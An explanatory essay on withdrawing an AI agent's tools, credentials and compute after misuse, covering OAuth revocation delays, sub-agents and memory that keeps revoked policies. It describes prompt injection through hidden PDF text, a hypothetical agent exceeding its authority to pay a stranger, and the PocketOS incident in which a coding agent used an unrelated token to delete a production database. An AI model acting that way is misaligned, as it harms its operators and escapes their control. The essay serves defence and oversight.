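# Revoking an AI agent's tools, permissions or compute after misuse, and whether it prevents repeat misuse

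## What can be taken from an AI agent after misuse, and how might that prevent a repeat?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it call tools (to send an email, query a database or move money) and act over many steps towards a goal. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task, and its providers are the companies that serve the model, the tools or the computing power. When an agent has taken part in something harmful, operators and providers can revoke a permission, credential or resource, which means ending it before it would have expired. The effect is harder to predict than when a firm cancels the company card of an employee who abused it, because an agent has many separable parts and anyone with access to the same model can start another agent in seconds.

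A hypothetical building-supplies firm runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads the invoice mailbox, checks each invoice against the orders and supplier records in a database, and pays through a banking tool. It can pay up to €20,000 without a human signature. Under its instructions, only the finance manager may change a supplier's bank details. One day the agent sends €18,400 to an account that belongs to none of the firm's suppliers. The bank cannot recall the money, and the finance manager wants to be sure this won't happen again.

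### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has no single part to switch off. A bare language model consists of a prompt, a set of weights and an output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent adds to these: tool interfaces, a memory store, channels to other agents, credentials for external systems, a file system, and a state that lasts for minutes or hours. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, a statement by the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent more coarsely into model, harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to everything else), tools and environment. It warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. For revocation, it is useful to divide an agent by what someone can withdraw.

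| What the firm or a provider withdraws | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained numbers that produce the outputs) | Every agent that runs on that copy of the weights | Agents on other copies; the bank credential, which other software could use |
| Instructions | Behaviour that came from the instructions | The same model with the same tools and access |
| Memory | The influence of stored notes, including any that a fraudster planted | The mailbox, through which the same text can arrive again |
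| Credentials (keys, tokens or certificates that a system accepts as proof of permission) | Payments under that credential | Email and database work; any other credential within the agent's reach |
| The payment tool | This agent's direct payments | Email, database, and requests to a colleague to pay |
| Computing power | Every process on those machines | Payments already in the bank's queue; stored weights; valid credentials |
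| The operator's account with a provider | Everything the firm runs there | The people, and their access to other providers |

Revoking credentials takes care because each payment depends on two permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital-identity standards body, distinguishes the agent's own identity as a piece of software from the authority a user has delegated to it, and observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the finance manager, the bank can't block the agent separately. It can either block the manager's access, which also stops her from making payments, or leave the agent's access in place.

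Misuse can recur even after a drastic withdrawal if the agent's memory is left in place. In a system that keeps nothing between sessions, a planted instruction affects only one session, but with a memory store it persists, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. If the firm replaced the model but connected the new one to the old memory, the new model could still read the fraudster's instruction.

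Removing tools raises a different problem, because what an agent can do depends on how its tools combine. A file reader and an email sender are each harmless alone, but together they can send documents out of the company. So the finance manager cannot tell whether removing the payment tool is enough without checking which tools remain. An agent with email and the supplier database can still write to a junior colleague, attach a convincing invoice and ask for a transfer. Any sub-agents it has started may also keep running with their own permissions after the parent process ends.

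An agent's tools, permissions or compute can be restricted without being removed entirely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists steps that companies serving models can take, including blocking particular users, capping the number of prompts or tool calls, restricting features, forbidding certain uses or tools, and, at the extreme, taking the model off the market. The building-supplies firm could similarly lower the agent's payment limit to €500, or let it prepare payments that a person then releases. For now, we assume that the bank or a gateway (the checkpoint that allows or denies an agent's call to a tool) applies such a change immediately, though the actual speed depends on the engineering.

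### Three ways for the money to go astray

The bank statement shows the same €18,400 whichever of the following happened.

A person may have directed the harm. For example, an accounts clerk might tell the agent to pay an invoice she has made up into an account she controls, and the agent complies.

Planted instructions may also have hijacked the agent. For example, a fraudster might email a PDF invoice with white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance manager has approved the change. The model then treats the text as an instruction. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists hijacking first among the exploits that may affect agent systems. The weakness is hard to design away partly because, as South notes, an agent may have to work out what the user has authorised from a scanned invoice or a forwarded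 email thread, whereas ordinary software receives a button click or a completed form.

In the remaining version, nobody intends any harm. The supplier's account has closed, so the payment bounces. The agent, still trying to settle the invoice, finds an account number in a three-year-old email. Without being asked, it exceeds its authority by editing the supplier record and paying that account, which now belongs to a stranger.

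Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, divide the causes of divergent behaviour in almost the same way, into user instructions, hijacking and malfunction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, add human negligence, which can apply to more than one of the invented versions. Somebody at the firm carelessly gave the agent write access to supplier records it was never supposed to change, which made the overreach possible, and probably the hijacking too. Misreading a digit in an account number is an ordinary error within the agent's permissions and does not count as misuse here.

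The invoice agent's overreach does not show that it had a motive. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through a lack of competence in unfamiliar situations. The invoice agent may have failed to apply a rule about bank details to a case that the rule's author had not pictured. The cause of the overreach makes a considerable difference to what a sanction can do.

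### Incapacitation, deterrence, correction

The vocabulary for how a sanction might prevent a repeat comes from the study of criminal punishment, and most of it carries over.

Incapacitation prevents repeat misuse by removing the means, and it works only for as long as they are unavailable. An agent without a payment tool, a bank credential or any indirect way to obtain a transfer cannot pay the wrong party, whatever caused the first payment and whatever the agent is disposed to do. Access has to be withdrawn from everything and everyone that holds it, including the running process, other agents that share its credential, and the clerk if she can log in herself.

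Deterrence works when somebody expects a loss and chooses to refrain. The clerk may refrain because she would lose her access and her job. Onlookers, such as clerks at other firms with similar ideas, may also refrain if they hear about the penalty. Revoking the payment tool of the victim's agent does not deter the fraudster who planted the white text, because he loses nothing.

Scholars disagree about whether sanctions can deter an AI agent itself. The common law of agency lets a principal end an agent's authority, and Kolt notes that such enforcement measures also deter breaches because they leave the agent worse off after one. He doubts this would work on AI agents, which do not by default value money, freedom or reputation. Building such concerns into them would create a new problem, since an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues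 argue that sanctions can deter an AI agent that has no fear or consciousness, as long as it pursues its goals competently and learns that it faces a sanction that would obstruct them.

They add a condition, though, which they explain with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter her. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the authorities must punish both. The same question of whom to punish arises with AI agents. If every instance (a single running process with its own context and credentials) pursues its own task, the loss has to fall on the instance that misbehaved. If many instances pursue one shared outcome, ending any one of them does little to hinder that outcome.

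The invoice agent raises a more basic obstacle, because Tuesday's instance has ended and Wednesday's starts with a fresh context. Unless somebody writes the sanction into its instructions or memory, the new instance has no information about any loss. If somebody does, an observer will struggle to tell whether the agent now avoids the act because of the expected loss or because its instructions are clearer.

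A clearer instruction would count as correction, the analogue of rehabilitation. Correction removes the cause of the misuse by changing the model, its instructions or its environment. The provider might train the model to disregard instructions inside documents. The firm might strip hidden text from attachments, or call suppliers on a known number before accepting new bank details. Revocation alone seldom removes the cause, because taking away the banking tool does not change the weights that produced Tuesday's payment. The exception is when an excessive permission was itself the cause. If the agent should never have had write access to the supplier records, permanently removing that access is a correction as well as an incapacitation.

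More often, revocation gives a company time to make a correction. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a company restricts prompts per hour after a wave of misuse. It lifts the general limit only after spending several months identifying the culprits and adding further restrictions and tracking. If the invoice agent had got its payment tool back on Friday with nothing else changed, revocation would have prevented a repeat only for the three days it lasted.

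### Four meanings of "repeat"

Suppose the white text caused the misuse, and the finance manager ends the running process and cancels its bank credential. Whether this prevents a repeat depends on what counts as one.

Stopping an instance prevents that instance from repeating the misuse, because it no longer exists. This success is nearly automatic. Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly one chat session, tied to one user and one context window, so closing the window would have the same effect. Stopping the instance is still worthwhile while a theft is in progress, when it may keep a loss of €18,400 from growing to €200,000. But someone has to know which instance to stop. User accounts only distinguish users, and access tokens usually identify a user or a device. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes an identifier for each instance, similar to the process numbers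 an operating system uses to restrict one program without affecting the rest, but acknowledges that others could steal these identifiers.

*The same model does it again.* Another instance of the same model reads invoices at a plumbing wholesaler and is just as susceptible to hidden text. The finance manager's revocation has no effect there. Only the model's provider could act on every instance it serves, and even the provider could not reach copies on other people's machines.

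*The same operator uses an agent again.* The building-supplies firm has a backlog of invoices, so on Thursday it starts a new agent, issues a new credential, and connects the same mailbox. If the clerk had been responsible for the misuse, she could open an account elsewhere and continue.

*Anyone causes the same harm.* The fraudster sends the same PDF to forty other companies, some of which run agents on different models, and one of them pays.

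The revocation therefore completely prevents repeat misuse by that instance but does nothing to prevent the harm. Misuse can also recur when the same operator uses a new model or the same model runs under a new operator. A claim that revocation "worked" means little unless it specifies whether the revocation stopped the instance, the model, the operator or the harm. An operator may reasonably care most about its own next payment, while a bank, a regulator or the next victim cares about the fraud.

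### Displacement, and what detected cases leave out

Misuse may move to another account, tool, service or target after one route is closed. This resembles what criminologists call displacement, in which burglars respond to police patrols on one street by shifting to another street, hour or method. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company whose model is under attack through cleverly written prompts considers keeping it open to a list of trusted customers. It decides against this because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts and continue from there. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a shutdown may send ordinary customers to a competitor, and fraudsters can switch too.

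The chance that misuse will move elsewhere is rarely a reason to leave a route open. Switching routes takes effort, the next route may work less well, and some people give up. A clerk who stole because it was easy may not bother if it takes a second account and a forged identity. But for society as a whole, revocation prevents only the misuse that doesn't reappear elsewhere, and a provider that monitors only its own service can't measure how much that is.

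A provider can count only the misuse it detects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its service is misused 200 times a month and it catches 30% of cases, or 60. It closes the accounts it has caught and tightens its rules. As a result, 50 of the monthly cases stop for good and another 90 move to a different service. The remaining 60 stay, under new accounts and with better disguises, and the provider now catches only 15% of them, or 9. Detected misuse on its service has fallen by 85%, but total misuse across both services has fallen by only a quarter, from 200 cases a month to 150.

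A fall in the detection rate *p* after a round of bans is realistic. Complete monitoring is rarely if ever possible, as Kolt observes of principals and agents in general, and the people who remain will tend to be those the provider finds hardest to spot. The number of detected cases, *D*, can also rise when misuse falls. After a scandal, a provider may look twice as hard, so that *p* rises from 30% to 60% while misuse drops from 200 cases to 120, and *D* goes up from 60 to 72. A provider can treat a fall in *D* as a fall in misuse only if it knows that *p* held steady and that the missing cases did not move elsewhere.

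## How is access withdrawn, and when has the agent really lost it?

When the finance manager revokes the invoice agent's access to the payment tool, the agent can keep paying until the last gateway between it and the bank starts refusing its calls. The delay can be as short as a single call or longer than a day, depending on how the change reaches the gateways. Payments the bank has already accepted go ahead unless the bank stops them.

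### From the order to the refused call

Agents commonly get access through OAuth, a standard that lets software act on someone's account without knowing the password. An issuer (the "authorization server" in OAuth's terms) gives the agent two tokens. The agent presents the access token with every call. When that token runs out, the agent exchanges a longer-lived refresh token for a new one. Suppose the gateway in front of the bank checks the access token once and then caches the result, meaning that it keeps its own record that this agent may pay invoices. A revocation has to reach that record:

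1. The finance manager orders the revocation, and the issuer marks the token as invalid in its own database.
2. The issuer sends a notice to the gateways, or to a receiving service that passes notices on to them.
3. Each gateway replaces its cached permission with a refusal.
4. The agent makes its next call, and the gateway denies it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the invalidation of a token as immediate, but acknowledges that some servers may have the information before others. The length of the delay depends partly on the kind of token. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the gateway has to check with the issuer on every call, so a revocation takes effect on the next call. Others are self-contained, and the gateway can check them without contacting anyone. This saves time and keeps payments running if the issuer is offline, but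 a revoked token still passes the check until the gateway receives notice of the revocation or the token expires.

The standard also allows revocation to do less than the finance manager expects. It requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the issuer supports only the minimum, she can stop the agent from renewing its access, but the access token it already holds works until it expires. The issuer also returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received a string that was never valid, so she may well get a success message if she pastes in the wrong token.

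### How many calls get through

The simplest way to end access is to wait for the token to expire. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, tokens last an hour. If an administrator deletes a user's account, the service may take up to an hour to respond, until the existing token expires.

Active revocation shortens the wait by sending a notice when a security event occurs. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard that lets one service notify another that an account has been compromised or a session has ended. Microsoft aims to respond in near real time with its own version, continuous access evaluation, but warns that a notice may take up to 15 minutes to spread.

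Relying on notices can also let an agent keep its access for longer if one goes missing. Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, in sessions that it can end early by notice, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). If the notice never arrives and nothing else intervenes, the agent could keep its access for more than a day.

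The residual exposure is the number of calls that get through after the order to revoke access. If an agent makes *r* calls a second, and the last gateway starts denying them *T* seconds after the order, the exposure is at most *r* × *T*. For example, an agent that makes 2 calls a second and loses access after 300 seconds can make up to 600 calls. The table applies the same rate to the delays above.

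| What ends the access | Longest delay | Calls at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway asks the issuer on every call | One call | At most 1 |
| A notice that takes 5 minutes | 300 seconds | 600 |
| A notice that takes 15 minutes | 900 seconds | 1,800 |
| Expiry of a one-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
| Expiry of a 28-hour token after a lost notice | 100,800 seconds | 201,600 |
| A limit of 50 calls per token | Any | 50 |

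Most calls do no harm by themselves. But if one call in a hundred is a payment, 600 calls include six payments, which could cost the firm €120,000 at the invoice agent's limit of €20,000 per payment. Revocation time is also counted only from when somebody gives the order. If the finance manager takes two days to notice the first wrong payment, even an instant revocation comes two days late.

With several gateways, the exact number of calls that get through is the sum of each gateway's call rate times its delay. Suppose eight gateways share the 2 calls a second equally. If four deny the agent after 10 seconds and the other four after 300, then 310 calls get through. If the agent retried its refused calls at the slower gateways, the total would rise back towards 600.

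Unlike the other entries in the table, a limit on the number of calls makes the agent's speed irrelevant. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues this formally and adds that analyses which treat revocation as instantaneous underestimate the damage. Where the issuer pushes out revocation notices, most of the harm occurs after it sends a notice and before the gateway confirms it. South also recommends limits on use, arguing that nobody can guarantee timely revocation across a whole system. But the limit has to apply to all gateways together, since eight gateways that each allow 50 calls would let 400 through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which two purchasing agents might both buy the last permitted item, by having the system check what remains and reserve it in one indivisible step.

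A token's lifetime is a poor guide to whether the agent still needs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through it. If the firm used tokens that lasted only ten seconds, the agent would have to keep renewing them. If each renewal needed a person's approval, people would tire of the requests and grant standing permission, giving the agent the lasting access that short-lived tokens are meant to prevent.

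### Why a delivered notice is not a completed revocation

Operators normally rely on a status message to tell whether a revocation has finished. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages and shows that most such messages come too early to confirm that it has finished.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
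| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiving service has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving service has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has gone through at any gateway during a stated period |

They count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it (C0) and every gateway on a fixed list meets both C4 and C5. The stages in between only show progress. Even a verdict of "complete" covers only the listed gateways, the expected calls and the stated period, so a gateway the firm forgot to list could still let the agent through.

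The argument that receipt cannot prove enforcement rests on two runs whose records are identical up to C3. In one, every gateway installs the refusal. In the other, the receiving service fails to pass the notice to one gateway, which allows a call. A rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict on both runs, so it either wrongly declares the revocation complete in the failed run or can never confirm the successful one. The operator needs evidence from the gateways and the systems they protect, or a stronger guarantee, such as gateways that refuse everything when they lose contact.

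Existing standards don't require that evidence. Liu and colleagues point to an IETF draft standard, *Global Token Revocation* (2026), which distinguishes an accepted request from a completed revocation. But its definition of completion covers only the issuer, and it doesn't require receipts from gateways.

To measure the consequences, the researchers ran an experiment on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran the identity server Keycloak and its database, two receiving services (A and B), a file service, a database service, a program that sent the calls, and a controller that introduced the fault. Each receiving service passed notices to four gateways. In each round, the researchers opened a session, logged out to trigger a revocation, and sent 225 calls. Each call that a gateway allowed would create one file or one database row, and they counted these files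 and rows separately from the gateways' own reports.

A network rule blocked only receiver B's messages to its four gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the revocation looked successful up to C3. Its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, or 49.78% of the 225, and each call created its file or row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of 16 machines. The gateways denied every call when delivery was normal, and again after the researchers lifted the block.

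Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how bad an unnoticed failure can be, but not how often such failures happen in practice, because they imposed this fault themselves. They also fixed the figure of 112 in advance by assigning that many calls to receiver B's gateways.

In those rounds, a program replayed a fixed list of calls. The researchers also tested a live agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small older OpenAI model, on ten file and database tasks from a public benchmark. They revoked its access after its first tool call and let it choose what to do next. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of 20 runs. The gateways denied them all, and nothing changed in the files or the database. When the notice stopped at the receiving service, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 of 20 runs. All of them got through, making 145 changes.

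The exposure calculation treats the call rate as fixed, but in the live runs the agent made fewer calls when it was refused. In runs where it tried at all, it made about two more calls per run after a refusal, compared with 19 when its calls succeeded. Refusals seem to have cut short most of its attempts as well as blocking them. This evidence comes from one weak model on one machine, and only 4 of the 60 runs in this part of the study passed the benchmark's check.

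Delivering revocations more reliably takes more messages. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and suppressed the revocation notices to 20% of them. When gateways regularly fetched a log of revocations (polling), each let through an average of about 51 calls after the revocation. When the issuer pushed out notices and a separate channel repaired missed ones, the average fell below one, but this took about eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the notices suppressed, the repair method still let through fewer than two calls per gateway but exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance. Asking the issuer about every request took 600 messages per gateway. If gateways also refused all requests whenever the issuer didn't answer, a fifth of legitimate access was lost.

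### Shared keys, sub-agents and leftover identities

All this assumes that the invoice agent has its own credentials. If it shares a key with the firm's stock-ordering agent, revoking the key stops both, and the finance manager can't tell from the log which of them made the payment. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation slow and incomplete. One of the practitioners in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends one key per agent. He has also used a broker, software that holds the keys and grants access on demand, so that the agent never has a key.

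Separate keys help less once an agent delegates work. If the invoice agent has started one sub-agent to read the mailbox and another to make payments, the cancellation has to pass from the parent to everything it started to stop them too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this approach, which engineers call cascading revocation.

OAuth offers a limited form of this. When an issuer that supports revoking access tokens revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant. A payment sub-agent whose token came from a different grant would keep its access. The firm could require each sub-agent to get its token from the central issuer, which would then have a record of every token to cancel. South notes that this simplifies revocation but slows the agents down. Alternatively, agents could use tokens that the holder can restrict and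 pass on without contacting the issuer. These suit fast-moving groups of agents, especially across company boundaries, but South considers revoking a chain of them largely unsolved because there is no clear way to cancel tokens that agents have already passed on.

Heartbeats let an operator cut off an agent's sub-agents without finding each one. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme where a sub-agent's credential depends on regular proof that its parent is still live. When the operator revokes the parent, the proofs stop and the sub-agent's access lapses. If access lapses 30 seconds after revocation, a sub-agent that makes 2 calls a second can make at most 60 more. The scheme relies on accurate clocks and secure keys. Sub-agents would also stop if their parent merely lost its network connection.

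Cancelling everything below the parent can also revoke too much. The payment sub-agent might serve the payroll department as well, on the payroll manager's authority. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking only the link from the invoice agent and keeping the sub-agent active as long as another valid chain of permission supports it. But the sub-agent could then finish the invoice agent's work under payroll's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) would let the sub-agent continue only after the system has formally switched each piece of work to a permission that is sufficient without the revoked one.

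An agent may remain in the firm's directory even after all its credentials stop working. South warns that it may keep its registration and trust relationships, which somebody could later use to issue new credentials. Deprovisioning permanently removes the identity itself and all its entitlements. The firm deletes the identity at its central identity provider, which notifies every connected service. Those services then remove the agent from their access lists, and the firm transfers or closes any files and accounts the agent owned. Some of these entries are easy to miss. One of IT Brew's interviewees gives the example of a setting in Google's cloud that accepts tokens from Microsoft's identity service and remains after the agent is gone unless someone deletes it.

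IT Brew's interviewees disagree about how much to remove. One would deactivate a retired agent and archive its prompts and knowledge base so that the company can restore it quickly. Another would remove its artefacts until it is almost as if the agent had never existed. After misuse, the firm needs the records to establish what happened, but it can store them where no agent can run or read them. It would not want a quick way to restore the agent before it knows the cause.

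### What revocation leaves in place

Revocation affects only future requests, even when it reaches every gateway and sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, and that changing access does not take back information someone has already received.

Zhu and Wang describe how this can mislead an operator who has taken every step that seems necessary. Suppose the invoice agent has scheduled a payment for Friday. On Thursday the finance manager cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation. She then revokes its token and checks that its process has ended. All three reports are true, but the bank still pays on Friday because its scheduler does not check the token again. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, treats cancellation as a request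 that relies on the recipient's cooperation, so a confirmation does not prove that all the work has stopped.

Their remedy has two parts. The issuer retires the authority, and then each service that carries out actions adds a fence, which is a rule to reject anything that still relies on that authority. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through after they cancelled the task or retired the authority at the issuer, but adding the fence blocked it. They tested 17 cases on their own software, without a real bank or cloud provider. The procedure reports that the authority is closed, that it is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never counts a missing response as success. If the bank offers no way to query, block or expire a scheduled payment, the finance manager cannot establish that the agent's authority has ended, even if she revokes all of its tokens.

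So the firm has a list of jobs beyond the revocation itself.

| What remains | In the invoice agent's case | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets the agent has read | The supplier database's password, found in a shared file | Rotate them: issue a new password and disable the old one |
| Credentials it created or passed on | The payment sub-agent's token | Revoke each one, or fence it off at the bank |
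| Queued and scheduled work | Friday's payment | Cancel it at the bank and confirm the outcome |
| Completed actions | An altered supplier record; the €18,400 | Restore the record; ask for the money back |
| Data already sent | A supplier list emailed to a stranger | Warn the people affected and replace any secrets in it |
| Notes in memory | "The finance manager approved the new bank details" | Find and remove them, including copies and later notes based on them |

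Rotation comes early in the list because revoking the agent's own token does not disable the database password. The agent, or anyone who copied the password from it, can still use the password without that token. Microsoft advises companies to rehearse the whole sequence, from disabling the agent's identity to rotating credentials and reversing its actions, as they would test any other feature.

### Revoked rules that stay in memory

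The notes in an agent's memory are harder to clean than the table suggests. Many memory systems keep outdated facts and mark them as invalid, so that the firm can later reconstruct what information its agents had. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examined whether the mark has any effect, using revoked rules held in memory rather than revoked credentials. A gateway that denies a payment does so whatever the agent's memory contains. The study is relevant to what an agent tries to do with the access it still has, or what its replacement tries to do with the access it receives.

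Researchers loaded five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed the company to send personal data to outside vendors, and the new one forbade it. An agent then received an ordinary question, retrieved the relevant records and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They repeated this with nine scenarios and nine models, ten times each.

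When given only plain text stating that a policy had changed, the systems mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded the revocation. Graphiti recorded it in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep did not pass that record to the application, so the application couldn't act on it.

When the researchers entered the change explicitly, langmem and cognee deleted the old policy, and mem0 withheld it by default. Graphiti and mem0 with its filter switched off each returned the revoked policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model and ranked it above its replacement. Across these two set-ups, the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The claim in the study's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong, given mem0's result with explicit entries. The claim in the body that none did so in every case is more defensible.

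The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both are cheaper models, so greater capability did not obviously help. The agents saw two contradictory policies with nothing to show which was current, and the old one was often worded more emphatically.

The defences that worked acted before the agent read anything. A filter that removed records marked as revoked cut unsafe actions from 699 to none. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts only reduced the rate of unsafe actions to 37.2%. Checking the agent's chosen action reduced it to 18.1%, but that check used the text of the revoked policies, which a real deployment would not have. A guard that withheld the older of two contradictory records matched the filter where records were marked and stopped some unsafe actions where they weren't. Without marks, however, it sometimes withheld current policies, and on two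 of the systems it did slightly worse than no defence.

In a further test on Graphiti, the agents had decoy tools that only recorded each attempt to use them. The agents invoked a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left that number unchanged, because the revoked policy permitted actions that the guardrail's rules did not classify as dangerous. This suggests that blocking a few commands while leaving the tool in place may achieve very little. It isn't evidence against revoking the tool itself, since an agent without a shell or an outgoing channel could not have used them at all.

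The filter can also miss a decision that an agent has written down. After the 62 runs in which the first agent had invoked a dangerous tool, the researchers stored that agent's decision in memory and asked a second agent an ordinary question. The second agent repeated the unsafe act in 42 of them. When the filter screened what the second agent read, it still repeated the act in 13, because the filter removes only records marked as revoked and the first agent's note can still be stored as current. If the invoice agent has noted that it paid a supplier's new account on the finance manager's approval, deleting the fraudster's original message leaves that note for the next agent to find.

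## Which withdrawal fits which misuse, and who can order it?

After the wrong payment of €18,400, the building-supplies firm can respond with anything from a lower payment limit to a complete shutdown. A narrow measure helps only if the firm has correctly worked out what went wrong. Broader measures depend less on that diagnosis, but they also stop work that had nothing to do with the misuse. The firm can't apply all of these measures itself, because the company that serves the model, a cloud company or a government controls some of them.

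### From one tool to the whole model

Most such lists originate from the toolbox in *Deployment corrections*. In this 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues describe what a company that serves a model can do, from restricting particular users to shutting the model down completely. Agents were mostly experimental then, but one option fits them closely. The company can limit a model's autonomy so that it answers questions but does not carry out tasks. Shutdowns also vary in severity. The company can take the model off the market, destroy it, cut the power to the machines that host it, or bar its return until an independent review approves.

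Since then, operators and the services that agents call have taken over much of this control. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, an executive at the security company DigiCert advises firms to give each agent its own identity on their cloud platform, so they can limit or revoke one agent's access at a time. Some services now delay an agent's destructive actions so a customer can undo them. In September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level product meant to monitor agents and quarantine any that leave their boundaries.

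Applied to the invoice agent, the range looks like this.

| Measure | Effect on the invoice agent | Who can apply it | What else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool | It cannot use the banking tool | The firm or the bank | Automatic payment of genuine invoices |
| Remove write access | It can read supplier records but not change them | The firm | Routine updates, such as a new phone number |
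| Lower the spending limit | Payments above €500 fail | The firm or the bank | Large genuine payments |
| Require approval | It prepares payments and a person releases them | The firm | Speed, and somebody's working day |
| Suspend the account | It loses its model | The model's provider | Every other agent the firm runs there |
| Switch off a model feature | It can no longer open attachments, for example | The model's provider | Every customer who uses the feature |
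| Withdraw the model | It stops until the firm connects another model | The model's provider | Every customer's agents on that model |
| Withdraw computing power | Its processes end | Whoever controls the machines | Anything else that runs on them |

Measures further down the table affect more people but do not necessarily prevent more misuse. If the agent overreached by editing a supplier record, removing its write access would have prevented the loss with almost no disruption. Suspending the firm's account would still have let the firm connect a different model to the same database with the same excessive permission.

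### Matching the measure to the cause

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment from remediation, which roughly correspond to incapacitation and correction. In their example, a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the account contains the incident, unless the user has already circulated the design. Remediation means changing the model so that it no longer gives such help, which is worth doing even if containment has failed.

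If the accounts clerk directed the theft, the appropriate measure is to withdraw her access to the agent and to any other system she could use to pay herself. Removing the agent's banking tool would inconvenience her colleagues, and she might still be able to make the transfer by hand. Retraining the model would be of limited help, because a fake invoice can look exactly like a real one. Requiring a second person to release each payment would help, unless that person approves whatever the clerk submits.

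If white text in a PDF hijacked the agent, revoking the banking tool stops the losses immediately but doesn't remove the cause. The PDF is still in the mailbox, the fraudster can send another, and the model still treats text inside documents as instructions. Even without the banking tool, the agent could follow instructions in a new PDF to email the supplier list to a stranger. Banning the operator would be worse, because the operator is the victim and the fraudster never needed an account with the provider.

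An overreach calls for two measures because it has a local cause and possibly a general one. Permanently removing the write access deals with the local cause. The general cause would be a tendency in the model to work around obstacles with whatever access it can find. The plumbing wholesaler's agent would share that tendency, and banning the building-supplies firm would not correct it. Only somebody who controls the model can do that, though the firm can limit the harm on its own systems.

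The firm rarely knows on the first day which of these happened, so it makes sense to start with a broad, easily reversed suspension, keep the records, and replace it with a narrower measure once the cause is clear. O'Brien and colleagues note an exception from cybersecurity, where defenders sometimes leave an attacker's access open for a while to find out who the attacker is and how to keep them out. Doing this with a payment agent would be reckless unless the bank quietly held every transfer.

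### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, shows how little revocation can do after an agent has overreached. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that the company's customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

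The founder, Jer Crane, says in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which required a token. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to a passage by Crane quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, and nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

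When Crane questioned the agent, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted that way. The agent's actions are still enough to call this an overreach, because nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that token for the task.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is consistent on the main points. The token covered everything in the customer's account, the broadest of Railway's four kinds of access, and he concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests sent directly by software, like the agent's, took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. Railway's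 *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) gives this incident as the reason for the change.

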